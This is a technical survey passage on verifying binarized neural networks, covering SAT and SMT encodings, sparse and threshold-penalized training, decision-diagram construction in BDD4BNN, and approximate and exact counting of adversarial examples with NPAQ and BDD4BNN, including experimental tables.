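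Cheng and colleagues reduced the formula by removing duplicated work. All neurons in a layer receive the same inputs, and each counts how many agree with its weights. If two neurons have identical weights for 50 of those inputs, their counts over those 50 are equal, and the formula needs to compute that number only once. A group of p neurons that share q weights saves (p − 1)q counting steps. Finding even the single best group is NP-hard, so they used a greedy search.

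They tested whether any image can score highly for two classes at once, such as "stop" and "priority road". Unlike local robustness, this is a property of the entire input space. For an MNIST network with three hidden layers of 100 neurons, the solver proved in about two minutes that no input gives two particular classes 90% of the maximum score. Sharing the counts halved that time. It also let the solver find, in 11 minutes, an input that gives both classes 60%. Without sharing, that search reached its 90-minute limit.

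Sharing was less reliable on traffic signs. On a network with 2,352 input bits and three layers of 500 neurons, it slowed one proof from 31 minutes to 41, and another query ran out of time with or without it. Cheng and colleagues suspect that queries are hardest near the score at which the answer changes from yes to no. On their largest network, which had three layers of 1,000 neurons, the plain encoding ran out of memory, whereas the shared one answered each of four queries in under ten minutes. However, all four answers were inputs with the undesired behaviour, so the experiment did not show that the method could prove a property of a network that large.

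### Training the network for the solver

By 2020, researchers had started to change the networks as well as the encodings. Narodytska and colleagues trained networks with 1,100 hidden neurons and 623,000 weights. The formulas for ordinary binarized networks of this size mostly exceeded a 10-gigabyte memory limit, and they reported no verification results for these networks.

Their first remedy was to allow weights of zero. During training, any weight whose underlying real value is close to zero is set to exactly zero, which removes its input from the count. If the three-input neuron had weights (+1, 0, 0), only x₁ would remain, and the threshold would be ½(1 + 0.5), rounded up to 1, so the neuron would copy x₁. Their second remedy was a training penalty that encourages the lower and upper bounds on a neuron's sum to have the same sign. When they do, the neuron's output is constant and the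 verifier needs no constraint for it.

Zero weights reduced the MNIST network from 623,000 weights to 32,000 and its accuracy from 96.5% to 96.4%. The smallest version, which combined both remedies with a penalty on large weights, had 20,000 weights and an accuracy of 95.2%. On the other two datasets, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and MNIST with photographic backgrounds, the sparse networks were more accurate than the dense ones. In all but one setting, the solver settled at least 95% of the queries within 100 seconds.

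A network can be easier to verify than another but less robust. At a radius of five grey levels, the solver found adversarial examples for 13 of 100 images on one sparse MNIST network, and for 43 of 100 on the version trained to have constant neurons, which was quicker to verify.

*Efficient Exact Verification of Binarized Neural Networks* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) changed both the solver and the training. Its solver, MiniSatCS, handles cardinality constraints without converting them into clauses. For each constraint, it keeps separate counts of the literals known to be true and those known to be false, and draws a conclusion as soon as the counts allow one. This made verification more than a hundred times faster than with the unmodified solver.

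The training changes made a larger difference. Jia and Rinard found that the earlier way of setting weights to zero left a much smaller share of zeros in convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, than in the rest of the network. In one MNIST network, only 16% of the first layer's weights were zero, compared with 84% in the third. Their alternative learns separately which weights to keep and which sign each should have, and it set between 83% and 92% of the weights in every layer to zero. The mean solving time fell from 756 seconds to 0.002 seconds, and accuracy from 97.59% to 97.35%.

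For a larger network they also penalized high thresholds. A low threshold makes the neuron's output easier to infer from a few inputs. The effect on accuracy depended heavily on the task:

| Network | Penalty on thresholds | Mean threshold | Mean solving time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 148.3 | 2,443 s | 98.88% |
| MNIST | weakest | 4.3 | 33 s | 97.37% |
| MNIST | strongest | 2.7 | 0.005 s | 96.26% |
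| CIFAR-10 | none | 123.8 | 206 s | 53.91% |
| CIFAR-10 | weakest | 3.1 | 0.010 s | 40.80% |
| CIFAR-10 | strongest | 2.1 | 0.009 s | 35.17% |

Some of the unpenalized runs reached a one-hour limit, so their true mean verification times are higher. On MNIST, the strongest penalty lowered accuracy by 2.6 percentage points and made verification almost instantaneous. On CIFAR-10, even the weakest penalty lowered accuracy by 13 points. Strengthening it lowered accuracy by almost six more points and shortened verification by a thousandth of a second.

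### The price in accuracy

The networks in that comparison had already undergone adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Like rounding, the sign function is flat, which hampers attacks as well as training. With the standard workaround, one CIFAR-10 network was 22.8% accurate under attack, but its accuracy according to the exact verifier was 11.1%. A smoother substitute for the sign function's derivative raised the verified accuracy to 20.1%. Adding adversarial examples that the verifier had found raised it to 22.6%.

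Jia and Rinard compare their final networks with real-valued networks of the same architecture, using results published by Xiao and colleagues. "Proved" in the table is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. The radius is for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Dataset and radius | BNN: accuracy | BNN: proved | BNN: mean time | Real-valued: accuracy | Real-valued: proved | Real-valued: timeouts | Real-valued: mean time |
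|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.5% | 91.7% | 0.11 s | 99.0% | 95.6% | 0% | 157 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 96.4% | 77.6% | 0.12 s | 97.5% | 59.6% | 24.1% | 204 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 47.4% | 30.5% | 0.18 s | 61.4% | 41.4% | 9.6% | 366 s |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 35.0% | 22.6% | 0.18 s | 42.8% | 19.8% | 5.4% | 422 s |

Binarization lowered ordinary accuracy by between one and two points on MNIST, and by 14 and 8 points on CIFAR-10. The BNN has a higher share of images proved robust in two rows, but the timeouts could account for this. If every undecided image were robust, the real-valued networks would reach 83.7% and 25.2% in those rows and overtake the BNNs. A smaller real-valued network that was easier to verify reached 80.7% on MNIST at radius 0.3, also above the BNN's 77.6%.

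The speed advantage is too large for a difference in computers to explain, but the input format accounts for part of it. Jia and Rinard round each pixel to a multiple of a fixed step, and for adversarially trained networks this step is twice the perturbation radius. Except for exact ties, a perturbed pixel can then round to at most two values.

In return, the BNNs allow a definite answer for every image. The verifier never timed out on these benchmarks, so the shares of images proved robust are exact. Attacks alone would have overstated robustness. On MNIST at radius 0.3, a smaller BNN kept 80.7% accuracy under a standard attack, but its true robust accuracy was 66.4%.

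### Logic gates and truth tables

Sparse training pushes each neuron towards a function of a few bits, and some architectures use such functions from the start. In a logic-gate network, each neuron takes two bits as input and computes one of their 16 possible Boolean functions, such as "and" or "exclusive or", which is selected during training. Four clauses are enough to describe each neuron, one for each combination of its inputs, so the formula needs counters only where the output layer adds up votes for each class.

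In a truth-table network, each neuron has a few more inputs, and a table lists its output for every combination of them. A neuron with six inputs has a table of 64 rows and needs at most 64 clauses. The table doubles in size with each additional input, which limits how many inputs a neuron can have.

Both designs keep the formula small, but a small formula can still be hard to solve. Two-input gates are enough to build any Boolean circuit, and deciding whether a circuit can produce a given output is NP-complete. Whether a trained network is easy to verify therefore has to be tested by experiment, as with sparse BNNs.

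### Networks that are only partly binary

A purely Boolean translation requires every layer to pass on bits, but some popular designs, such as XNOR-Net, mix binarized layers with real-valued ones. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (Amir, Wu et al., 2020) extends Marabou to handle these mixed networks. Marabou gives every neuron a tentative real value and repairs violations one at a time. If a neuron's sum is negative but its tentative output is +1, Marabou changes the output to −1 and then adjusts the layers that depend on it. If the repairs do not converge, it splits the problem into two cases, depending on whether the sum is negative.

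Each split can double the work, so good bounds are valuable. Suppose an input x lies between −1 and 1, two neurons have sums 3x + 1 and −4x + 2, and y is the total of their outputs. Either sum can be positive or negative, so interval analysis gives only a lower bound of −2 for y. Amir and colleagues enclose the step of the sign function in a trapezoid, which a linear-programming solver can handle, and obtain a lower bound of −8/9. Since y can only be −2, 0 or 2, it must be at least 0.

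In their experiments, however, computing these tighter bounds slightly reduced the number of queries solved. Which neuron to split mattered far more. The best strategy preferred neurons in early layers whose range was balanced around zero, because the two resulting cases were then about equally hard. On a fully binarized MNIST network with 220 hidden neurons and 90% accuracy, switching off this strategy reduced the number of solved queries from 458 of 500 to 218. Each query was limited to 5,000 seconds on eight processor cores.

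A small XNOR-Net, 71% accurate on Fashion-MNIST, was harder to verify. With a two-hour limit, Amir and colleagues settled 203 of 300 queries. The 138 proofs took an average of nine seconds each, and the 65 adversarial examples took an average of 22 minutes. Many of the 97 queries that timed out may therefore have undiscovered adversarial examples rather than difficult proofs, but the results don't establish this.

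Mixed-integer programming also allows real-valued layers. Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, represent each sign function with a variable β that is either 0 or 1. If a neuron's normalized sum z lies between a negative lower bound l and a positive upper bound u, the constraints are

lβ ≤ z ≤ u(1 − β), output = 1 − 2β.

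Setting β to 1 forces z to be at most 0 and the output to be −1, while setting β to 0 forces z to be at least 0 and the output to be +1. When z is exactly 0, the constraints allow both outputs, although the real neuron gives +1. This could produce a false adversarial example but not a false proof. Floating-point errors in the solver can also be a concern, as with MIPVerify.

On MNIST images reduced to black and white, Lazarus and Kochenderfer verified a BNN in about 0.2 seconds per image. The BNN classified 95.6% of test images correctly, against 98.2% for a real-valued network, and the solver proved 88.2% robust at radius 0.1 and 61.8% at radius 0.3. They report that verification was about ten times faster than for the real-valued network. That network's times, timeout rates and percentages proved robust are identical to those Jia and Rinard took from Xiao and colleagues, so the two networks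 were probably not timed on the same computer.

They also tested one property of an aircraft collision-avoidance controller. A BNN with 8-bit inputs satisfied it, and the proof took 5.7 seconds, compared with 41 seconds for the real-valued controller. A BNN with full-precision inputs violated it. Both BNNs fitted the training data less well than the real-valued controller, with losses (a measure of error) of 1,634 and 2,174, compared with 1,203.

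In *Verifying Properties of Binary Neural Networks Using Sparse Polynomial Optimization*, Yang, Đurašinović and colleagues (2024) give up completeness for speed. If a is the sign of b, then a² = 1 and ab ≥ 0. These conditions reduce verification to minimizing the correct class's lead subject to quadratic constraints. That problem is still intractable, so they replace each product of two variables with a new variable and require the matrix of new variables to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every matrix of true products satisfies. A solver can minimize over this larger set efficiently. If the minimum is positive, the network is robust; otherwise the result is inconclusive.

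The method depends on how closely the larger set fits the real one. Yang and colleagues tighten the fit by adding constraints that are redundant in the original problem but not in the relaxed one. The resulting bounds are up to 55% more accurate than those from the linear relaxations that mixed-integer solvers use. The method accepts continuous inputs and can measure the radius as a Euclidean distance, which most BNN verifiers cannot do. Yang and colleagues report average speedups of 4.5 times when the radius limits each pixel separately and 11.4 times for Euclidean distance, and speedups of more than 50 times for some large perturbations.

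## Decision diagrams for binarized networks

A binary decision diagram (BDD) represents how a binarized network classifies every input in a region of inputs. Once the diagram is built, counting the inputs in a class takes time proportional to the number of nodes. A SAT solver finds one adversarial example per search, and each further question about the same region requires a new search.

BDD4BNN builds these diagrams from the cardinality constraints that describe each neuron. The diagrams are ordered, meaning every path tests the variables in the same order. They are also reduced, meaning no two nodes represent the same function and no node has two edges that lead to the same node. For a given variable order, each Boolean function has exactly one reduced diagram.

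### From one neuron to a grid

A diagram for "at least k of n literals are true" can test the literals one by one, keeping track only of how many have been true and how many false. Zhang and colleagues arrange the nodes in a grid with k rows and n − k + 1 columns. The node in row i and column j is reached after i − 1 true and j − 1 false literals, and it tests the next one. A true literal leads down one row, and a false literal leads right one column. A path that leaves the grid at the bottom has met k true literals and ends in "true", while a path that leaves at the right has met too many false literals for k to be true and ends in "false".

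The three-input neuron used as an example earlier outputs +1 when at least two of x₁, not-x₂ and x₃ are true. Its grid has four nodes:

- The top left node tests x₁. If x₁ is true, the path goes to the bottom left node, and otherwise to the top right.
- The top right node tests x₂, with one false literal so far. If x₂ is false, the literal not-x₂ is true and the path goes to the bottom right. If x₂ is true, the path ends in "false".
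- The bottom left node also tests x₂, with one true literal so far. If x₂ is false, the path ends in "true", and otherwise it goes to the bottom right.
- The bottom right node tests x₃, with one true and one false literal so far. The value of x₃ decides the result.

The algorithm fills in the last row first, from right to left, and then works upwards. Both successors of a node exist by the time the algorithm reaches it, so each node takes constant time to build. The finished diagram has k(n − k + 1) nodes plus the two leaves. For a neuron with 784 inputs and a threshold of 392, that is about 154,000 nodes.

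The input region needs a diagram as well. A Hamming ball of radius r contains the inputs that agree with the centre in at least n − r positions. This is another cardinality constraint, so the same algorithm builds a grid of (n − r)(r + 1) nodes. With 784 black-and-white pixels and a radius of 4, a grid of 3,900 nodes represents 15.7 billion images. BDD4BNN also accepts regions in which chosen positions vary freely and the others stay fixed, and the diagram for such a region is a chain with one node for each fixed position.

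### Joining neurons and blocks

To describe a whole block, BDD4BNN gives each neuron an output variable and turns its grid into a diagram for the statement "this variable is true exactly when the constraint holds". The conjunction of these diagrams contains every input pattern paired with the output pattern it produces. The program builds this conjunction recursively, splitting the neurons into two halves, building a diagram for each half, and joining the two. This takes as many conjunctions as adding neurons one at a time, but it is faster because the intermediate diagrams are smaller. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on a network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 100 and 50 neurons in *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks*, an extended version of the BDD4BNN paper. At radius 4, splitting reduced the time from 6,319 seconds to 1,599.

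The program then works out which output patterns can occur. It removes the input variables from the block's diagram and keeps an output pattern if at least one input in the region produces it. The next block handles only these feasible patterns. On a network with 100 inputs and hidden layers of 50 and 20 neurons, the program finished in 0.4 seconds at radius 2 with this step. Without it, the program reached the eight-hour limit or used up 256 gigabytes of memory. The step helps only when few patterns are feasible. In two small networks whose region was the entire input space, almost every pattern could occur, so the step added work without helping.

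To compose two blocks, the program matches the outputs of one with the inputs of the next and removes the shared variables, which leaves a direct relation between the network's input and the later block's output. At the output layer, it builds a separate diagram for each class from that class's constraints. The final diagram for a class is true for exactly those inputs in the region that the network assigns to that class. A user who cares only about mistakes involving one class can build just that class's diagram.

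If the network is robust, the diagram for the original class is the same as the region's diagram. For a network with 784 inputs and an image of a 0, the diagram at radius 4 had 3,901 nodes, which matches the 3,900 nodes of the Hamming ball's diagram plus a leaf. The program can also reuse a diagram when the radius changes. It intersects the existing diagram with the new region if the radius shrinks, and analyses only the added inputs and merges the results if it grows.

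Building the diagrams directly from the cardinality constraints is much faster than starting from the clauses that a SAT solver would use. Zhang and colleagues tried to convert such clauses into diagrams for four networks at three radii, and all 12 attempts timed out after eight hours. The direct construction took between 0.3 seconds and half an hour.

### Why small constraints can produce a huge diagram

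The diagram for one neuron needs a separate node only for each possible count. A diagram for several neurons with different weights needs a node for each combination of counts, and after i inputs there can be up to 2^i combinations, one for each input pattern. The conjunction of two diagrams can have as many nodes as the product of their sizes. Removing variables takes time exponential in the number of variables in the worst case.

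The size of a decision diagram can depend as much on the order of the variables as on the function. For example, a diagram that checks whether x₁ equals y₁, x₂ equals y₂, and so on for 20 pairs needs 60 nodes if each x comes immediately before its y. If all the x variables come first, the diagram needs a different node for each of their 2^20 patterns, and more than three million nodes in total. A single neuron's grid has the same size in any order because only the count matters, but a network's diagram lacks this symmetry. Finding the best order is NP-hard in general. Zhang and colleagues use a fixed order, with pixels row by row and each block's inputs before its outputs.

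This order makes the diagrams for wide layers large. Once a path has tested all of a block's inputs, the only remaining condition is that the output variables match the pattern the block produces. Different patterns give different conditions, so the block's diagram needs at least one node for every feasible output pattern. A layer of 50 neurons has 2^50 possible patterns, although the number of feasible ones cannot exceed the number of distinct input vectors that reach the layer.

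A better order or construction could help in many cases, but probably not in all. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) shows that even deciding whether a two-class BNN ever outputs +1 is NP-complete. A finished diagram answers that question immediately, because the diagram of a function that is never true is just the "false" leaf. No known method can therefore build a diagram quickly for every BNN.

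### How far the construction scales

Zhang and colleagues tested BDD4BNN on 12 networks for MNIST, with images reduced to between 9 and 784 black-and-white pixels. The networks' accuracy ranged from 12% to 88%, compared with 10% for random guessing among the ten digits.

Diagrams for the entire input space were feasible only for very small networks. The diagram for a network with 36 inputs and hidden layers of 15 and 10 neurons required 10,925 seconds and 152.8 million nodes, and the network classified only 27% of test images correctly. Building the diagram for a network with 64 inputs and 10 hidden neurons reached the eight-hour limit.

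Restricting the region to a Hamming ball made larger networks feasible. Each of eight networks was paired with ten images, one per digit. All 80 runs finished at every radius from 2 to 4, but only 75 finished at radius 5 and 48 at radius 6. The times below are averages over the runs that finished. If fewer than ten finished, the number that did is in brackets.

| Inputs | Hidden layers | Accuracy | Radius 4 | Radius 5 | Radius 6 |
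|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 10 | 49.2% | 0.1 s | 0.7 s | 2.9 s |
| 100 | 50 | 73.3% | 109 s | 2,293 s | 17,811 s (5) |
| 100 | 100 | 75.2% | 653 s | 17,399 s (9) | none |
| 100 | 50, 20 | 71.1% | 45 s | 1,147 s | 12,491 s (9) |
| 100 | 100, 50 | 77.4% | 1,429 s | 17,039 s (6) | none |
| 100 | 50, 30, 30 | 80.6% | 101 s | 1,909 s | 20,484 s (5) |
| 784 | 30, 50, 50, 50 | 88.2% | 6.6 s | 12 s | 238 s |
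| 784 | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 87.0% | 17 s | 403 s | 11,058 s (9) |

Doubling a single hidden layer from 50 to 100 neurons made the construction six times slower at radius 4. Adding two layers of 30 neurons after a layer of 50 hardly changed the time. The two networks with the most inputs and layers were among the fastest, even though a ball of radius 4 contains about 3,800 times as many 784-pixel images as 100-pixel images.

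The 2023 extension separates the effect of width from that of input size more clearly. Analyzing a network with 784 inputs and four layers of 50 neurons took an average of 74 seconds at radius 4 on one processor core. For a network with the same inputs but only half as many neurons, all 100 in a single layer, the analysis finished for only four of ten images and took about three hours for each. Extra inputs add so little time probably because changing a few pixels out of 784 barely changes a neuron's count. Most neurons then keep the same output throughout the region, and few output patterns are feasible.

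The results for 100 inputs are less impressive than they look because a ball of radius 4 contains only 4.1 million images. A program that checks a million images per second, a modest speed for a binarized network this small, would take about four seconds, compared with 653 seconds for the diagram of the network with 100 hidden neurons. With 784 inputs, the diagram has a clear advantage. A ball of radius 6 contains about 3 × 10^14 images, which would take the same program ten years to check, whereas the diagram for the network with a first layer of 30 neurons took four minutes on average.

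### Building diagrams in parallel

The main technical addition in the 2023 extension is parallel construction, which Zhang and colleagues tried within each operation on diagrams, across the parts of a block, and across all the blocks of a network. Running single operations in parallel helped on large problems, and building the two halves of a block or the ten class diagrams at the same time helped further. Building all blocks at once did not help. It prevents the program from using the feasible patterns, because a block's feasible inputs are unknown until the program has processed the previous block.

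With 39 parallel workers on a 20-core machine, the time for the 36-input network over its entire input space fell from 10,947 seconds to 111. Part of this gain came from switching to a different BDD package, which took 2,412 seconds with one worker. The 64-input network still timed out.

The extension tested Hamming balls on 12 networks, four of them trained on Fashion-MNIST, with ten images each. The parallel version finished 119 of 120 runs at radius 4 and 95 at radius 5, while the sequential version finished 108 and 69. On small problems, coordinating the workers took longer than the construction. At radius 5, 21 of the parallel version's 25 failures came from running out of memory rather than time, so more processors alone would not have solved most of them.

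### Reading explanations from a diagram

A finished diagram can also show which input bits determine a classification. Zhang and colleagues extract two kinds of explanation. A prime-implicant explanation is a set of input values that is sufficient for the class within the region, but would not be if any value were dropped. Essential features are the values shared by all inputs in the region that receive the class, so they are necessary for it.

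For the three-input neuron, setting x₁ to true and x₂ to false guarantees an output of +1 whatever x₃ is, so these two values form a prime-implicant explanation. The other two explanations are x₁ and x₃ both true, and x₂ false with x₃ true. Over all eight inputs, the output +1 has no essential features, because no single value is common to every input that produces it. If the region contains only inputs in which x₁ is false, the output is +1 only when x₂ is false and x₃ is true, so both values become essential.

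Zhang and colleagues applied this to the network with 784 inputs and four hidden layers of 50 neurons. They let the 28 pixels in the top row of an image vary freely. For an image of a 0, the explanation contained none of these pixels, which proves that all 268 million versions of the top row leave the classification unchanged. For an image of a 1, they found a set of top-row values that guarantees misclassification as a 4. They also computed the pixels shared by all images that are within radius 4 of an 8 and that the network mistakes for a 4.

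Most explanation methods for neural networks estimate how much each input contributes to a decision. A BDD gives an exact answer, but only for its region. The result for the 0 does not cover cases where pixels elsewhere in the image also change.

### Other ways to obtain a diagram

Shih, Darwiche and Choi published an earlier method in 2019 that learns the diagram by querying the network. It adapts Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning finite automata. The method obtains the network's outputs on particular inputs and builds a diagram that matches them. A SAT solver then searches the region for an input on which the diagram and the network give different outputs. If it finds one, the method refines the diagram and tries again. If there is none, the diagram is exact in that region.

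The number of questions depends on the size of the final diagram. According to Zhang and colleagues, a diagram with n nodes and m variables takes n comparisons by the SAT solver and 6n² + n log m questions about single inputs. A diagram of 1,000 nodes would need 1,000 comparisons, each an NP-complete problem, and about six million questions about single inputs.

They compared the two methods on a network that Shih, Darwiche and Choi had used. The network has 64 inputs and five hidden neurons, and distinguishes handwritten 0s from 8s with 94% accuracy. When every input in the region had the same class, the learned diagram had a single node and took at most 1.7 seconds to learn. The diagrams were larger around a drawing of a smiling face, which resembles neither digit. At radius 5, learning took 25,645 seconds and direct construction took 0.09. The learned diagram had 12,297 nodes and the directly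 constructed one had 13,127, so the difference in time came from how the methods built the diagrams, not from their size. At radius 6, learning ran out of time, while direct construction took a quarter of a second.

*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020), from the group that developed the learning method, also moves towards direct construction. It gives an algorithm that compiles each neuron in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning the time grows with the numerical size of the weights rather than their number of digits. It also uses sentential decision diagrams, which generalize BDDs by allowing branches on conditions involving several variables. In a case study on handwritten digits, two networks trained on the same data were both very accurate but differed greatly in robustness.

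BDD4BNN's grid requires every weight to be +1 or −1, so that a count is enough to determine the output. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) addresses neurons with binary inputs and outputs but real-valued weights. A diagram for such a neuron has to distinguish running weighted sums, which can take far more values than a count.

More recent work has returned to constraint solvers. Like MiniSatCS, the solver in *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks* (2025) works directly on cardinality constraints. The method handles networks with thousands of neurons, while the largest network in the BDD4BNN experiments had 200 hidden neurons. It supports counting as well as yes-or-no questions, so BDDs are no longer the obvious choice for quantitative verification of larger networks. *Efficient Certified Reasoning for Binarized Neural Networks*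 also identifies soundness errors as a weakness of some earlier tools, a concern that applies to any verifier whose answers can't be checked independently.

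## Counting how many inputs fail

A yes-or-no robustness check gives the same result for a network that fails on one input in a region as for a network that fails on half the inputs. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020), a survey of counting methods, notes that a few counterexamples seem acceptable in a neural network, though conventional software verification allows none. The same problem arises when comparing a compressed network with its original. In *SimCert* (2026), Li, Song and Li imagine two compressed networks that both fail a strict check, even though one deviates from the original on 0.5% of inputs and the other on 10%.

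Quantitative robustness is the number or share of adversarial examples in a region. It is easy to work out for the earlier three-input neuron, which outputs +1 when at least two of x₁, not-x₂ and x₃ are true. At the input (1, 0, 1), with 1 standing for true, all three are true. Flipping one bit leaves two true, so the output stays +1, but flipping two or three bits changes it.

| Radius | Inputs in the region | Adversarial examples | Share |
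|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 50% |

Counting the inputs that fail is generally harder than finding one. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (Baluta, Shen and colleagues, 2019) proves that counting for binarized networks is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary Boolean formula. The paper therefore estimates the count with a guaranteed accuracy.

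### Estimating a count with random constraints

Their tool, NPAQ, translates a binarized network and a property into clauses, much as the SAT-based verifiers do. The translation introduces helper variables, which can cause one input to be counted more than once. Suppose a formula should hold only when x₁ and x₃ are both true. NPAQ's encoding sorts the two bits into y₁ and y₂, with true values first, and requires y₂ to be true. The clauses allow y₁ to be either true or false, so the single valid input appears as two solutions. NPAQ therefore counts distinct input patterns instead of solutions, and Baluta and colleagues prove that this count equals the number of inputs with the property.

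There can be too many patterns to list, so NPAQ passes the formula to ApproxMC3, an existing program that adds random parity constraints. Each constraint covers a random subset of the input bits and fixes whether the number of 1s among them is even or odd. Each one removes half of the remaining patterns on average, so m constraints leave about one in 2^m. Once few enough remain, a SAT solver lists them, and the program multiplies their number by 2^m to estimate the total.

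At radius 3, the three-input neuron fails on (0, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Requiring an even number of 1s among x₁ and x₃ leaves two of these inputs, and doubling that count gives the correct estimate of 4. Requiring an even number of 1s among all three bits leaves three inputs and gives an estimate of 6, while requiring an odd number leaves one and gives 2. The program repeats the procedure with new constraints and takes the median, which limits the effect of constraints that split the failing inputs unevenly.

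If the true count is N and the estimate is r, the guarantee is that

N/(1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε)N

with probability at least 1 − δ. The user chooses ε and δ. Baluta and colleagues mostly used ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so for a true count of 1,000 the estimate lies between 556 and 1,800 at least 80% of the time. Typical errors may be much smaller. On three formulas, reducing ε to 0.1 changed the estimates by less than 10% but took between 11 and 26 times as long.

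### Robustness, fairness and trojans

Baluta and colleagues trained 84 binarized networks with up to 51,410 parameters and derived 1,056 formulas from them. NPAQ solved 97.1% of the formulas within the 24-hour limit for each. Robustness queries accounted for 26 of the 31 timeouts.

The robustness experiment used 30 MNIST images, each reduced to 100 black-and-white pixels. The table gives the average share of adversarial examples among images at each Hamming distance from the original.

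| Hidden layers | Accuracy | Distance 0–2 | Distance 3 | Distance 4 | Distance 5 | Timeouts at distance 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 76% | 11.1% | 16.5% | 17.5% | 22.3% | 0 |
| 50, 20 | 79% | 15.6% | 21.7% | 23.7% | 27.9% | 0 |
| 100, 50 | 80% | 10.3% | 14.9% | 16.3% | 24.0% | 4 |
| 200, 100, 100 | 88% | 13.2% | 16.0% | 21.2% | 38.7% | 17 |

Baluta and colleagues conclude that the most accurate network also has the most adversarial examples. This holds only at distance 5, where counting timed out on 17 of the 30 images and the average covers the other 13. At shorter distances, the network with layers of 50 and 20 neurons has more adversarial examples than the most accurate one.

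They also retrained the networks on adversarial examples and found that 11 of 16 retrained versions had more adversarial examples within distance 2 than the originals. The guarantee is too loose to support this comparison. If each estimate can be off by a factor of 1.8, two estimates of the same true count can differ by a factor of 3.24. The largest ratio in the experiment was 1.86. A region of radius 2 contains only 5,051 images, so running the network on all of them would have given exact counts almost immediately. Even at distance 5, there are only 75 million images.

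The fairness and trojan experiments involve far larger input spaces. In the fairness experiments, the networks used 66 bits of census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. NPAQ compared two copies of a network whose inputs differed in one attribute. When gender changed from female to male, the smallest single-layer network raised its prediction for 9.1% of possible inputs and lowered it for 2.1%. For the largest network, the figures were 5.8% and 10.2%, so the direction of the bias depended on the network.

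These results also give a rough check of NPAQ's accuracy. NPAQ estimated separately how often the prediction stayed the same, rose and fell, and the three shares should add up to 100%. Across four networks and three attributes, the totals range from 98.4% to 103.1%, which suggests errors of a few percent.

An attacker trains a trojaned network to output a chosen class whenever the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Given the trigger, NPAQ estimates how many of the 2^96 possible images containing it receive the attacker's class, but it does not detect trojans. For one network, the trojan worked on 77.7% of test images with the trigger but on only 0.19% of all possible images with it. For another, the figures were 12.0% and 25.4%.

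Random sampling can also estimate the share of inputs that fail. About 6,000 random inputs are enough to estimate a share of 20% to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, and a few tens of thousands would have given usable estimates of nearly every share reported for NPAQ. Baluta and colleagues argue that sampling needs an intractable number of inputs when failures are rare, and that their guarantee holds for any share. The guarantee matters for rare failures, but their experiments contain few of them.

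### Exact counts from a decision diagram

Once built, a decision diagram gives the exact number of failing inputs, however rare they are. The program works up from the leaves, calculating for each node the share of inputs that lead from there to "true". This share is the average of the two successors' shares, so each node needs only one short calculation.

In the diagram for the three-input neuron, the bottom right node tests x₃ and has a share of 1/2. The bottom left node leads to "true" or to the bottom right node, so its share is the average of 1 and 1/2, or 3/4. The top right node leads to the bottom right node or to "false", so its share is 1/4. The top left node's share is the average of 3/4 and 1/4, or 1/2, so four of the eight inputs produce +1 and the other four fail. To count the failures in a smaller region, the program subtracts the number of correctly classified inputs in the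 region from the region's size.

Zhang and colleagues used BDD4BNN to count very rare failures. In one test, they let the 28 pixels in the top row of an image of a 7 vary freely. The network classified 110 of the 268 million resulting images as an 8 and the rest as a 7. A random sample of a million images would miss all 110 about two times in three.

Because BDD4BNN builds a separate diagram for each class, it can also measure targeted robustness, meaning robustness against misclassification as one particular wrong class. This is useful because mistaking a dog for a cat, for example, may be tolerable where mistaking a tree for a car is not. A network with 784 inputs classified 2.8 billion of the 15.7 billion images within radius 4 of an image of a 1 as a 2, and none as any other wrong digit. Within that radius, it is therefore robust against every wrong digit except 2.

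Another measure is the maximal safe Hamming distance, the largest radius at which the share of adversarial examples stays within a chosen tolerance. BDD4BNN searches for it by starting from a given radius and shrinking or enlarging the region. With a tolerance of zero, eight of ten images had a safe distance of at least 6 on the 784-input network. A network with 100 inputs and a single layer of 100 neurons misclassified four of the ten images before any perturbation, and the other six had safe distances from 0 to 4. Raising the tolerance to 3% increased one of these distances from 1 to 4.

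The result can depend on the starting radius, because the share of adversarial examples does not always rise with the radius. For the image of a 1, the share was 15.9% at radius 2, 21.1% at radius 3 and 17.6% at radius 4. With a tolerance of 20%, a search that starts at 3 shrinks the region and returns 2, while one that starts at 4 returns at least 4. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues call the distance "locally" maximal.

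### Comparing the estimate with the exact count

Zhang and colleagues ran NPAQ and BDD4BNN on four networks, ten images and three radii, 120 instances in all. BDD4BNN solved every instance, and NPAQ ran out of time on five. Depending on the network and radius, BDD4BNN was on average 5 to 1,340 times faster.

On wide layers, BDD4BNN's lead over NPAQ shrinks quickly as the radius grows. For the network with one layer of 100 neurons, NPAQ took 271, 920 and 3,862 seconds at radii 2, 3 and 4, while BDD4BNN took 0.65, 23 and 662 seconds. NPAQ's time grew about fourfold with each increase in radius, and BDD4BNN's about thirtyfold. If NPAQ's growth continued, it would need about 16,000 seconds at radius 5, where BDD4BNN averaged 17,399 seconds on the nine images it finished.

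The comparison gives little evidence that NPAQ breaks its guarantee, although Zhang and colleagues point out that fewer than the promised 80% of its estimates fell within the allowed range. Of the 115 estimates, 89 were within the range, 19 were too high and seven were too low. At exactly 80%, the expected number within the range is 92, and chance alone would produce 89 or fewer more than a quarter of the time.

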